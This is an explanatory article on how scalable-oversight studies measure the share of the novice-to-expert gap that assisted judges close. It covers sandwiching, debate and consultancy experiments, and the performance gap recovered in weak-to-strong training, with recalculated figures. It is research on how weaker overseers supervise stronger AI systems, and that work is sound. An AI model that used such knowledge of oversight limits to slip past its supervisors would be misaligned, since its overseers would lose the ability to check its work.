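# Measuring how much of the gap to experts assisted novice judges close

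## What the fraction of the gap closed measures

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems know more or can do more than the people checking their work. Experiments on it usually use a novice judge, a person or weaker AI model that must decide whether an answer is right but lacks the knowledge, skill or information to do so reliably alone. The judge works through some questions unaided and others with help, such as a stronger model's critique of the proposed answer, and the experimenters compare the two scores.

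Suppose that help raises a novice's accuracy from 50% to 70%. That closes most of the gap between novice and expert if experts score 75% on the same questions, but less than half of it if they score 95%. Some researchers therefore divide the novice's gain by the original gap and report the result as a fraction.

### The formula and its values

The calculation takes three scores. The *floor* is the score at which counting starts, usually that of the unassisted novice. The *assisted score* is what the novice achieves on the same task with help. The *ceiling* is whatever score the researchers count as full success, which may be that of experts, that of a stronger model, or a perfect score. The *gap* is the ceiling minus the floor, and so:

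fraction of the gap closed = (assisted score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With an expert ceiling of 75%, the example gives (70 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 20/25, or 0.80. With an expert ceiling of 95%, it gives 20/45, or about 0.44, even though the novice and the help are the same. With a perfect score as the ceiling, it gives 20/50, or 0.40. In that special case, the fraction is the share of the novice's errors that disappeared, since wrong answers fell from 50 in every hundred to 30.

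A fraction of 1 means that the assisted novice matched the ceiling, and a fraction of 0 means that the average did not change, though the help may still have had an effect. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes committees of human raters who answered 3,957 questions from several benchmarks. Their accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7% with Top-N, a form of AI help that offered them candidate answers. With a perfect score as the ceiling, that is a fraction of −0.02 (calculated here from the published figures). But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that the comparison model, Sonnet, got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The raters were making fewer corrections of their own, but the average barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

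A negative fraction means that the novice did worse with help than without. In the same experiment, accuracy on the FACTS benchmark was 26.3 points lower with Top-N than without it, so the fraction is negative for any ceiling above the floor. The paper presents these figures as comparisons between conditions and does not claim that the help caused the drop.

The fraction can exceed 1 when the ceiling is the experts' score rather than a perfect score, because experts make mistakes and a novice working with a capable model may make fewer. If the experts in the example had scored only 65%, the fraction would be 20/15, or 1.33. The more natural conclusion would be that the experts' score was not the limit of what anyone could achieve on the task, rather than that the novices closed 133% of a gap.

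The fraction is undefined if the floor and ceiling are equal, and if they are close together, ordinary noise in the scores can make it very inaccurate.

The following invented scores show how loosely the fraction and the gain in points hang together.

| Floor | Assisted score | Ceiling | Gain in points | Fraction of the gap closed | Points short of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 75% | 20 | 0.80 | 5 |
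| 50% | 70% | 95% | 20 | 0.44 | 25 |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 50% | 45% | 75% | −5 | −0.20 | 30 |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 20 | 1.33 | −5 |

A rise of four points across a five-point gap gives the same fraction, 0.80, as a rise of twenty points across a 25-point gap. The gain is the fraction multiplied by the gap, so a reader cannot work it out from the fraction alone. Somebody deciding whether to pay for the help would presumably want to know the gain in points. A reader asking whether the help can replace an expert would look at the fraction and also at the remaining shortfall, since closing 0.80 of a wide gap can leave many more wrong answers than closing 0.44 of a narrow one.

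### Experts in place of the truth

The practice of measuring assisted novices against experts owes much to *sandwiching*, a design that Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021. The name refers to the model's position between the novices, who are worse at the task, and the experts, who are better. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the proposal in detail and reported the first human experiment based on it.

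Their example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model such as GPT-3 was trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with much debunked research and many uninformed social media posts. The question is whether people without medical training, who may not consult a clinician or a medical text at any point, can get the model to give only appropriate advice.

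The experts have all the skill and knowledge that the task demands, and they judge in good faith. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. The model has most or all of what it needs to do the task but does not reliably do it when simply asked. The novices understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some crucial knowledge or skill. They may use the model however they like, but they may not use the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts come in only at the end to judge the result. Without this rule, a high fraction might only confirm that experts can teach novices.

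In the full design, the novices try to align the model until they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then compare its performance with that of a model aligned under their own careful supervision, rather than just taking the same test as the novices. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design for their own experiment by having novices only converse with a fixed model, without training it, and by replacing the experts with an existing answer key. These changes make an experiment far cheaper, but they acknowledge that without experts it is harder to measure the best performance that expert supervision could have produced. In terms of the formula, an answer key is enough to determine the floor and the assisted score, but not the ceiling. Researchers who want a ceiling must take an estimate of expert accuracy from elsewhere or use 100%.

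Although the worry is about AI systems that outperform experts, these experiments use experts because someone has to mark the novices' decisions. If no human can assess an AI system's policy recommendation, no human can tell whether a judge was right to accept it, and the experiment cannot produce a score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recommend tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise and hard for everyone else. Experimenters can then treat the specialist's evaluation as the correct answer and measure how much closer a given method brings non-specialists to it. The paper also suggests using finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data, so that the outcome supplies the answer.

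The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, hopes to reason by analogy from novices to experts, roughly arguing that if a method brings novices up to expert performance, that is evidence that it would give experts reliable performance beyond the human level. This evidence is indirect, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that techniques tested on weaker-than-human models may not scale past human level. Even a fraction of 1 does not remove that doubt, because it concerns a gap between two groups of people or models that already exist. On what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for a good answer, reasonable experts may also disagree, and the ceiling then depends on which experts the researchers recruited.

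Not every sandwiching study reports the fraction, and other figures are easily mistaken for it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that asks non-experts a series of small questions, mostly asking them to choose or rank options, and builds a website specification from their answers. In the main experiment, one language model played the non-expert and another graded each specification by the share of the user's requirements it satisfied. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the specifications, the score was 0.359 after ordinary free-form conversation and 0.554 with the new system. Zhou and colleagues report this as a gain of 54%, which is the increase divided by the floor (the free-form score). Dividing the increase by the gap between the free-form score and a perfect 1 gives 0.30 (calculated here from the published figures).

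The fraction has one clear advantage over a percentage improvement because it does not depend on where the scale puts its zero. On a test with two options per question, guessing yields 50%, and one might reasonably rescale the results so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100. Scores of 50 for unassisted novices, 70 for assisted novices and 75 for experts then become 0, 40 and 50. The fraction is still 0.80, because rescaling doubles both the gain and the gap. The percentage improvement was 40% before rescaling and is now undefined, because the unassisted score is zero.

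### Helping a judge and training a student

Many of the judges in this literature hear arguments before they decide. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such protocol, *debate*, for training AI systems. Two informed parties argue for opposing answers, or one criticises the other's answer, and a judge decides. Debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his colleagues thought had to be tested by experiment in any particular setting.

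*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single informed party argues for one answer, and the judge questions that party and then decides. The consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right half the time.

Either protocol produces an assisted score, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, put it into the formula directly:

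(protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

The questions in their experiments concern a short story. The naive judge sees only a question and its possible answers, while the expert judge also sees the whole story. For their AI judges, the expert can be the same model as the novice with access to the story, so the gap is a difference in information. A fraction of 0.5 would mean that hearing the arguments helped the judge half as much as reading the story would have.

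The fraction of the gap closed compares assisted judges with judges who had no help, so it doesn't show whether a simpler form of help would have done as well. A protocol could close a large fraction of the gap and still help judges no more than an ordinary conversation with the model would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies with human judges in which the tested forms of assistance had no overall advantage over open consultancy, where the judge just consults the model under evaluation. In earlier experiments, debate beat consultancy, but the consultants argued for the right answer only half of the time. The paper reports no known public test, as of 2025, in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant.

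Khan and colleagues call their measure *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. They took the name from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who coined it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for an experiment with no assisted judge. Burns and colleagues train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels. It then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and they train a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels. The floor is the weak supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels instead. The student's score takes the place of the assisted score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 0.50.

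Weak-to-strong studies calculate the fraction in the same way as judge studies, but a given value means something different. In a judge study, 0 means that the help did not improve the novice's decisions on average. In a weak-to-strong study, 0 means that the student did no better than the model whose labels it learned from, and 1 means that it did as well with flawed labels as with correct ones. Nobody in a weak-to-strong study tries to improve the supervisor's judgement. Burns and colleagues write that scalable oversight aims to improve human supervision, whereas they study how far a model can generalise beyond the supervision it gets. They also note that their set-up resembles sandwiching, with a weak and a strong model in place of Cotra's weak and strong humans, and suggest that researchers could use it to compare oversight methods too.

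When help improves a novice judge's decisions, the assisted score rises while the floor and ceiling stay the same, so the fraction rises. But when help improves a weak supervisor's labels and the researchers count from its new score, the floor rises too, and the fraction can fall even though both models have become more accurate. Suppose the supervisor in the example improves from 60% to 70%, and the student, learning from better labels, improves from 70% to 74%. With the ceiling still at 80%, PGR drops from 0.50 to 0.40.

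## Chatbot-assisted quiz takers and the choice of floor

When a chatbot can answer the questions itself, a novice who improves with its help may still score lower than the chatbot would alone. Researchers can therefore measure the gain from the unassisted novice's score, or from the higher of the novice's and the chatbot's solo scores. The fraction of the gap closed can differ a good deal depending on which floor they choose.

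### The first human experiment

Bowman and colleagues chose two sets of four-option questions on which they expected a chatbot to beat an unaided layperson but still make many mistakes. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialist knowledge that the novices lacked. QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, too little to finish the story, while the chatbot had the whole text.

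The chatbot was a 52-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. They answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a separate sample of 100 without it or any other outside resource. After each question they saw the right answer, which someone supervising a real system would not have. Bowman and colleagues allowed this so that participants could learn which ways of using the chatbot worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the feedback probably did not inflate the scores much.

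On MMLU, the conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets, which cleared the chatbot's memory of the exchange. Participants came to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong suggestion would not influence them. They also found it useful to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question and see whether the replies agreed. On QuALITY, which was timed, the conversations averaged 6.3 turns and participants hardly ever reset the chatbot. They mostly used it to find quotations, which they could check against the story.

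| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Human with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the best-prompt score, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times, a scoring model trained on human preferences picked one attempt, and the first model then used that attempt to answer. The MMLU prompt also contained five questions with their correct answers, which Bowman and colleagues expect to make this baseline somewhat artificially strong.

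The experts' 90% for MMLU comes from the paper that introduced the test, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its estimate of 89.8% combines the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the original exams (about 87% for the US medical licensing exam, for instance) with educated guesses where no such scores were available. The 93.5% comes from *QuALITY* (2021), where the "experts" were careful readers who had no time limit and could earn 50 cents per question for agreeing with the majority.

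The human scores cover four of the five participants on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task because those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, above the model's best result, and so were hardly novices. Including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 62.6% and 56.7% (calculated here from the published figures). The exclusion is defensible because sandwiching needs people who lack something the model has. But it lowers the floor, and Bowman and colleagues note that it also makes it harder to observe cases where the chatbot does not help at all.

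### Counting from the novice or from the model

Bowman and colleagues report accuracies and differences in percentage points. We calculated the fractions below from their figures, using the published expert estimates as the ceiling.

| Floor | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 18.2 / 32.8 = 0.55 | 28.2 / 44.9 = 0.63 |
| Better of human alone and model alone | 9.8 / 24.4 = 0.40 | 9.9 / 26.6 = 0.37 |

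Using the human's solo score as the floor measures how much the chatbot improved the novice's decisions. This is useful to an organisation deciding whether to give a chatbot to staff who will make the decisions either way. Using the better of the two solo scores measures whether the pair did better than either did alone. The model was the better of the two here, so this comparison shows whether participants did better by talking with the chatbot than they would have by accepting the model's answer. For oversight, this comparison is hard to do without, because a supervisor who is right less often than the model will, on balance, make things worse by overruling it.

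The human-model pair passed both tests on both tasks. The share of the gap closed is higher on QuALITY than on the other task when the floor is the unaided human, and slightly lower when the floor is the model. This is because unaided participants were much weaker on QuALITY, while the pair's gain over the model was almost the same on both tasks. With four people and 100 questions in each condition, 0.40 against 0.37 is weak evidence of a real difference.

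The model's score alone also depends on how it is prompted. If the floor is its score when asked directly, the model ties with the unassisted human on MMLU, so the fraction stays at 0.55 from either floor, while the fraction for QuALITY is 0.51. Weaker prompting can lower the model's score and make the human's contribution look larger.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers by a confidence-weighted vote, which gave assisted scores of 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY. On MMLU, the fraction of the gap closed is then 0.50 from either floor, because the pooled humans without help matched the best-prompted model at 66.0%. On QuALITY, it is 0.83 from the humans and 0.72 from the model. The pooled scores may be fairer to compare with the ceilings, because Bowman and colleagues describe both expert figures as group performance.

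### What the participants already knew

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues suggest in *Confirmation bias* (AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) that a person and a chatbot together outscored either one alone because participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. If so, the result need not mean that people can cross-examine a chatbot and tell its good answers from its bad ones.

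Their evidence comes from the conversation records of the 2022 experiment. Recchia and colleagues found that on MMLU, participants who got a question right had taken fewer turns on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 versus 5.6). The difference was larger in a replication dataset (3.6 versus 5.8). In both datasets, answers were less likely to be right after more than one turn. This evidence is weaker than it may look, because people probably talk longer about questions they find hard, and would get more of those wrong whether or not the questioning helped.

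Some arithmetic makes the explanation more plausible. If participants know some answers for certain and guess among the four options on the rest, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those answers and copy the model's on the remaining questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of the questions they copy, the pair scores 75.6% (calculated here). The assisted participants scored 75.4%. The match is this close partly by luck, since people are rarely either certain or clueless, and a model is likely to do worse on questions that people find difficult. Still, a pair can evidently beat both of its members by about 18 points without anyone weighing an argument.

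For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72.0%, below the 76.8% that participants achieved. Recchia and colleagues found no relation between conversation length and accuracy on this task, and they acknowledge that their explanation does not account for the QuALITY result. Participants could check a quotation against the story, which is a real form of supervision, but it requires access to the source.

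The gain from dividing up the questions this way shrinks as models improve. If the model in the MMLU calculation were right 95% of the time, the pair would score about 97%, two points more than the model alone. If the model could correctly answer every question the participant could, the gain would be zero.

### Novices with little to add

Recchia and colleagues then tested participants on questions they would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5 and could then revise their answer. In the instructions, the researchers told them that the assistant was usually but not always right, and passed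 on the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful.

The quiz takers' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. The chatbot clearly helped them, but they would have done better by copying its answers, since the model alone scored significantly higher, at 75%. With a perfect score as the ceiling, the fraction of the gap closed is 0.36 if the floor is the novice alone and −0.16 if the floor is the model alone (calculated here from the published figures).

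Participants did not defer blindly to the chatbot, and they reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had argued for the right answer this time and had not clearly contradicted itself afterwards. But the overall scores imply that participants also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 questions that the model had answered correctly (calculated here), which more than offset their gains.

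Before the conversation began, half of the participants read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. They scored 73% overall and the others scored 69%, which was not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, those who read the arguments did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, and their accuracy was no longer significantly below the model's. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

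For their other experiment, Recchia and colleagues wanted more committed participants and more thorough checking. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes without a chatbot. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

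The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, a difference well within chance. Ten more people, who were not randomly assigned, had only the web and saw no AI answer, and they also scored 73%. With a perfect score as the ceiling and either the web-only group or the model as the floor, every fraction of the gap closed lies between −0.08 and 0.04 (calculated here from these averages). The web-only average is an unreliable floor, though, because two of the ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment and two did worse than nearly all of them.

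Participants in both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the shift was smaller than when it was right. The same happened in a later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people who had read the answer first may have taken support for any one of its claims as support for its conclusion. The fraction need not reflect these shifts, because the scoring counts an answer as wrong whether the participant gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The 2022 experiment also showed overconfidence. Pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

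Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple protocols and settings they tested, and "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". All of their questions had two options, and some participants may not have tried very hard. The research questions that GPT-4 suggested were not very good either. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged only about 40% of these suggestions likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction.

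### Fact-checkers and their AI rival

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments and found that combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Experts can also fall short. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of physicians, AI help improved the physicians' scores modestly but left them below frontier models working alone. The physicians left many of the assistant's appropriate recommendations out of their responses. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the assistant.

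Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested people and an AI system on the same fact-checking task. Google DeepMind had raters judge whether single sentences from its Gemini chatbot's answers were accurate, and specially trained raters supplied the correct labels for all 1,918 sentences. Individual raters who could search the web but had no AI help were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. Help from this system made people more accurate over the whole set, but not more accurate than the system alone. The fraction of the gap to experts that they closed is therefore positive if the floor is unassisted human accuracy, but not if the floor is the AI's accuracy.

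On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, the AI scored 60.5% and unassisted raters 67.3%, while raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations scored 73.3%. Because unassisted raters outscored the AI, both ways of choosing the floor give the same fraction, 0.18 with a perfect score as the ceiling (calculated here). In a chart in the paper, the unassisted raters' score is 69.3%, which would reduce the fraction to 0.13. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, and had no significant gain overall.

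Jain and colleagues used this difference to divide the work, keeping the AI's verdict where it was confident and taking a majority vote of human raters on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy on the whole set was 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the AI's evidence. With the AI alone as the floor, these results close 0.13 and 0.29 of the gap to a perfect score (all fractions calculated here). With a single unassisted rater as the floor, they close 0.57 and 0.65, but some of that comes from pooling several people's votes. The researchers did not use separate data to set the confidence threshold, so the advantage over the AI may be smaller on new sentences.

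The effect of the help also depended on the raters. In a later round, raters with more practice scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences without help. The AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference, and its full output, including the verdict and a confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. The fraction of the gap closed is therefore −0.16 from the human floor and 0.24 from the AI floor (calculated here). These assisted raters scored higher than the AI alone but lower than unassisted raters, whereas in Recchia's conversation experiment assisted novices scored higher than unassisted novices but lower than the model alone. Using the better solo score as the floor gives −0.16 in both experiments. Using the human floor for both would have made Recchia's experiment look like a success, and using the AI floor for both would have done the same for this one.

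The better solo score also works poorly as a floor when a model outscores the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who had access to language models with experts and with the models alone. On one benchmark, HLE, the assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone 0.211, so people can still add something. On another, MBCT, the assisted novices scored 0.253, the experts 0.325 and the models alone 0.492. With the models as the floor and the experts as the ceiling, both the gap (experts minus models) and the gain (assisted novices minus models) are negative. Dividing the gain by the gap gives 1.43 (calculated here), which would normally mean that the novices had overtaken the experts, although they scored below both the experts and the models. A researcher with such results needs a higher ceiling, such as a perfect score, or should report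 the scores without a fraction.

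## Weak models training strong models

Researchers running a weak-to-strong study can set the ceiling by training a model on correct answers, so they don't need human experts. Burns and colleagues did this with a series of OpenAI models built like GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each value of PGR, their name for the fraction of the gap closed, comes from three further rounds of training.

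### Three rounds of training

Most of the experiments used 22 language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets. Burns and colleagues turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scored 50%. They kept some questions for testing and split the rest in half. They trained the supervisor on the true labels of the first half, then used it to label the second half, with a probability for each answer. They trained one copy of the large model, the student, on those labels and a fresh copy on true labels to set the ceiling.

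Training pushes the student to reproduce its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, so the student's better performance needs explaining. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining has already given the large model a good grasp of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task the researchers want. With unlimited data, they expect plain training to end in perfect imitation and a PGR of 0.

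Although the data were limited and training was short, some students began to copy their supervisors' mistakes before training ended. On the language datasets, stopping each run when its accuracy on true labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15, so a reported PGR partly depends on when training stopped. Burns and colleagues call stopping this way cheating, because it uses labels that the method is supposed to do without.

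### Language, chess and human preferences

With plain training on the language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically closed about half of the gap. The share of the gap closed (PGR) rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

Burns and colleagues then added a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for committing to its own answers even when the supervisor disagrees. The quantity that training minimises becomes:

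(1 − α) × mismatch with the supervisor's label + α × mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

The weight α rose from 0 to 0.75 early in the training of the largest students. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.80 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but made smaller students slightly worse.

The chess task was to find the best next move given the earlier moves of a game. PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.40 when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks. Burns and colleagues got better results by training progressively larger models, with each one labelling data for the next.

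Results were poor for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Plain training usually closed about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to real supervision, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots. These 2023 models are long out of date, but the measure is still in use, and in 2026 AI agents worked on raising scores on it.

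For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues summarise PGR by its median over the 22 datasets, which a single extreme value affects far less than it could affect a mean. In their main text, they give no rule for datasets where the gap is small or negative, though they mention that larger models do worse on some datasets even with true labels. If the ceiling falls below the floor on such a dataset, a student that beats its supervisor gets a negative PGR.

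The paper's image-recognition experiment shows that a better student can have a lower PGR. The supervisor, an early image classifier called AlexNet with 56.6% accuracy, labelled photographs for two stronger models.

| Strong model | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The second student got more photographs right and gained more over the same supervisor, so anyone choosing a model to use would prefer it. Its PGR is lower than the first student's because its ceiling is 11 points higher.

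### What the ceiling assumes

Burns and colleagues say the ceiling intuitively corresponds to "everything the strong model knows". This assumes that training on true labels brings out all the model's relevant knowledge and adds none.

Some of their own results show that the ceiling depends on the training method. On a subset of the language datasets, they left the large model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal activations. With true labels, this reached 72% on average, compared with 82% when they retrained the model itself. The ceiling would therefore differ by ten points even with the same model and type of label.

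For reward modelling, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested extra training in which the student predicted the text of chatbot replies, without labels showing which replies people had preferred. This training also improved models trained on true labels, so the ceiling model received it too. PGR still rose by roughly 0.10 to 0.20. Measured against the old ceiling, the rise would have looked larger, because part of it would have come from the extra training rather than from better use of weak labels.

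In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six datasets of human or AI preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, using two pairs of weak and strong models. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representations drift far from those of the original pretrained model. When tested on the same dataset that had supplied their training examples, students trained with ANCHOR scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling set by models trained on true labels. With plain training, students fell 1.01 points short of that ceiling.

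Around the average of −0.11, the ANCHOR students ranged from 3.16 points below the ceiling to 2.49 points above it across the 12 combinations of dataset and model pair (calculated here). Some may have scored high relative to the ceiling because the ceiling models had no anchoring. Le and colleagues used one ceiling for all the methods they compared, whereas Burns and colleagues gave their ceiling model the same extra practice as the student. Another possible reason is that preference labels are noisy, and a strong model that learns directly from them may pick up some of the noise.

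The figures for PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the harmlessness datasets, are harder to reconcile with the assumption. The strong Llama model scored 89.28% on that dataset's test questions after training on the dataset's own true labels, but 96.48% after training on the true labels of another dataset, RAIL. Even the weak Llama model, with an eighth of the parameters, scored 93.62% after training on RAIL. The strong model could evidently do much better on PKU-SafeRLHF than its ceiling of 89.28%, and the other model pair shows the same pattern.

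Some of the ceilings were also barely higher than the floors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the other weak model scored 87.97% and its ceiling was 88.05%, a gap of 0.08 points. A student that scored 89.20% therefore had a PGR of 15.4. On a dataset with a gap of 0.26 points, a student that scored 3.42 points below its supervisor had a PGR of −13.2. Le and colleagues warn that the ratio can become very large and negative when the gap is small, and they rely mainly on differences in points.

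EleutherAI, a research organisation that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one, and found tiny gaps at the top of the scale. It calculated PGR from the area under the ROC curve instead of from accuracy. This area is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

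On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999. The gap between floor and ceiling was at most 0.001, too small for PGR to reveal much about the training method, so the team excluded these datasets from its other results. PGR was positive on all 21 remaining datasets, which supports the basic finding of Burns and colleagues with different models. The team also trained simple classifiers on the strong model's activations. The plot shows that these often failed, but it cuts off the lowest PGRs, so readers can't see how bad the worst failures were.

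None of the team's changes to plain training helped consistently. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The EleutherAI team concludes that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That is possible, but several failed attempts are weak evidence for it, because an untried method might work.

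The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a PGR below 1. If the ceiling represents what the model already knew, a student that scores below it has left some of that knowledge unused. Both can hold if true labels also teach the strong model things it did not know, but then the ceiling overstates its prior knowledge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the ceiling understated what the model could do. A PGR of 0.80 therefore does not necessarily mean that weak labels brought out 80% of what the model knew.

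### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it learned from. Human supervisors may have to judge kinds of data they did not learn from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained AlexNet on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs corrupted by blur, noise, fog and other effects. The strong student learned from those labels, while the ceiling model learned from true labels for the corrupted photographs.

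When AlexNet labelled clean photographs, PGR was 0.74. With corrupted photographs, PGR was negative for 11 of the 19 types of corruption, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. That count uses results averaged over two versions of the experiment. PGR was negative for six types when Jeon and colleagues used a ready-made AlexNet, and for 14 when they retrained its final layer from several random starting points.

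The count of 11 is somewhat uncertain because it includes fog. The second version lists fog's PGR as −0.03, even though the student's average accuracy is slightly higher than the supervisor's (14.04% against 13.92%). But the student did clearly worse than the supervisor on several other types, and where it did not do worse, it usually gained little.

The following results come from the version with the retrained layer.

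| Corruption | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 40.6% | 43.7% | 58.9% | 0.17 |
| Zoom blur | 16.0% | 14.7% | 40.6% | −0.05 |
| Glass blur | 9.6% | 7.8% | 31.8% | −0.08 |
| Impulse noise | 4.0% | 3.4% | 38.3% | −0.02 |

With impulse noise, the PGR was only −0.02, but the student's accuracy was 0.6 points below its supervisor's, a relative drop of 15% (calculated here). The supervisor was already wrong on 96% of the photographs. The PGR is close to zero because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was 34 points. The corruption ruined the supervisor's accuracy but did much less harm to the ceiling model, which was trained on corrupted photographs with true labels. On clean photographs, where the gap was roughly 8 points, the same drop would have given a PGR of about −0.08 (calculated here).

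Jeon and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVEN, in which the student learns from several weak models and gradually gives some more weight than others. The student usually came to favour the most accurate weak model, even without true labels. On three other image collections, average PGR was 0.02 with plain training, 0.10 with an equally weighted group of three weak models and 0.16 with RAVEN. The paper describes the increase from 0.10 to 0.16 as a 55% improvement in PGR. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 51.5% over the same step. Both descriptions are correct, but the 55% figure can make a gain of less than two percentage points sound very large because the starting PGR was small.

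In the preference experiments of Le and colleagues, the supervisor stays on familiar ground and the change comes afterwards. Supervisor, student and ceiling model all learn from one dataset, and the test questions come from another in the same category. Le and colleagues compare the student with a strong model trained on the true labels of the test dataset, and they split the shortfall into two parts:

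- the *transfer* part: the score of the strong model trained on true labels from the test dataset, minus its score when trained on true labels from the original dataset;
- the *weak-supervision* part: the score of the strong model trained on true labels from the original dataset, minus the student's score.

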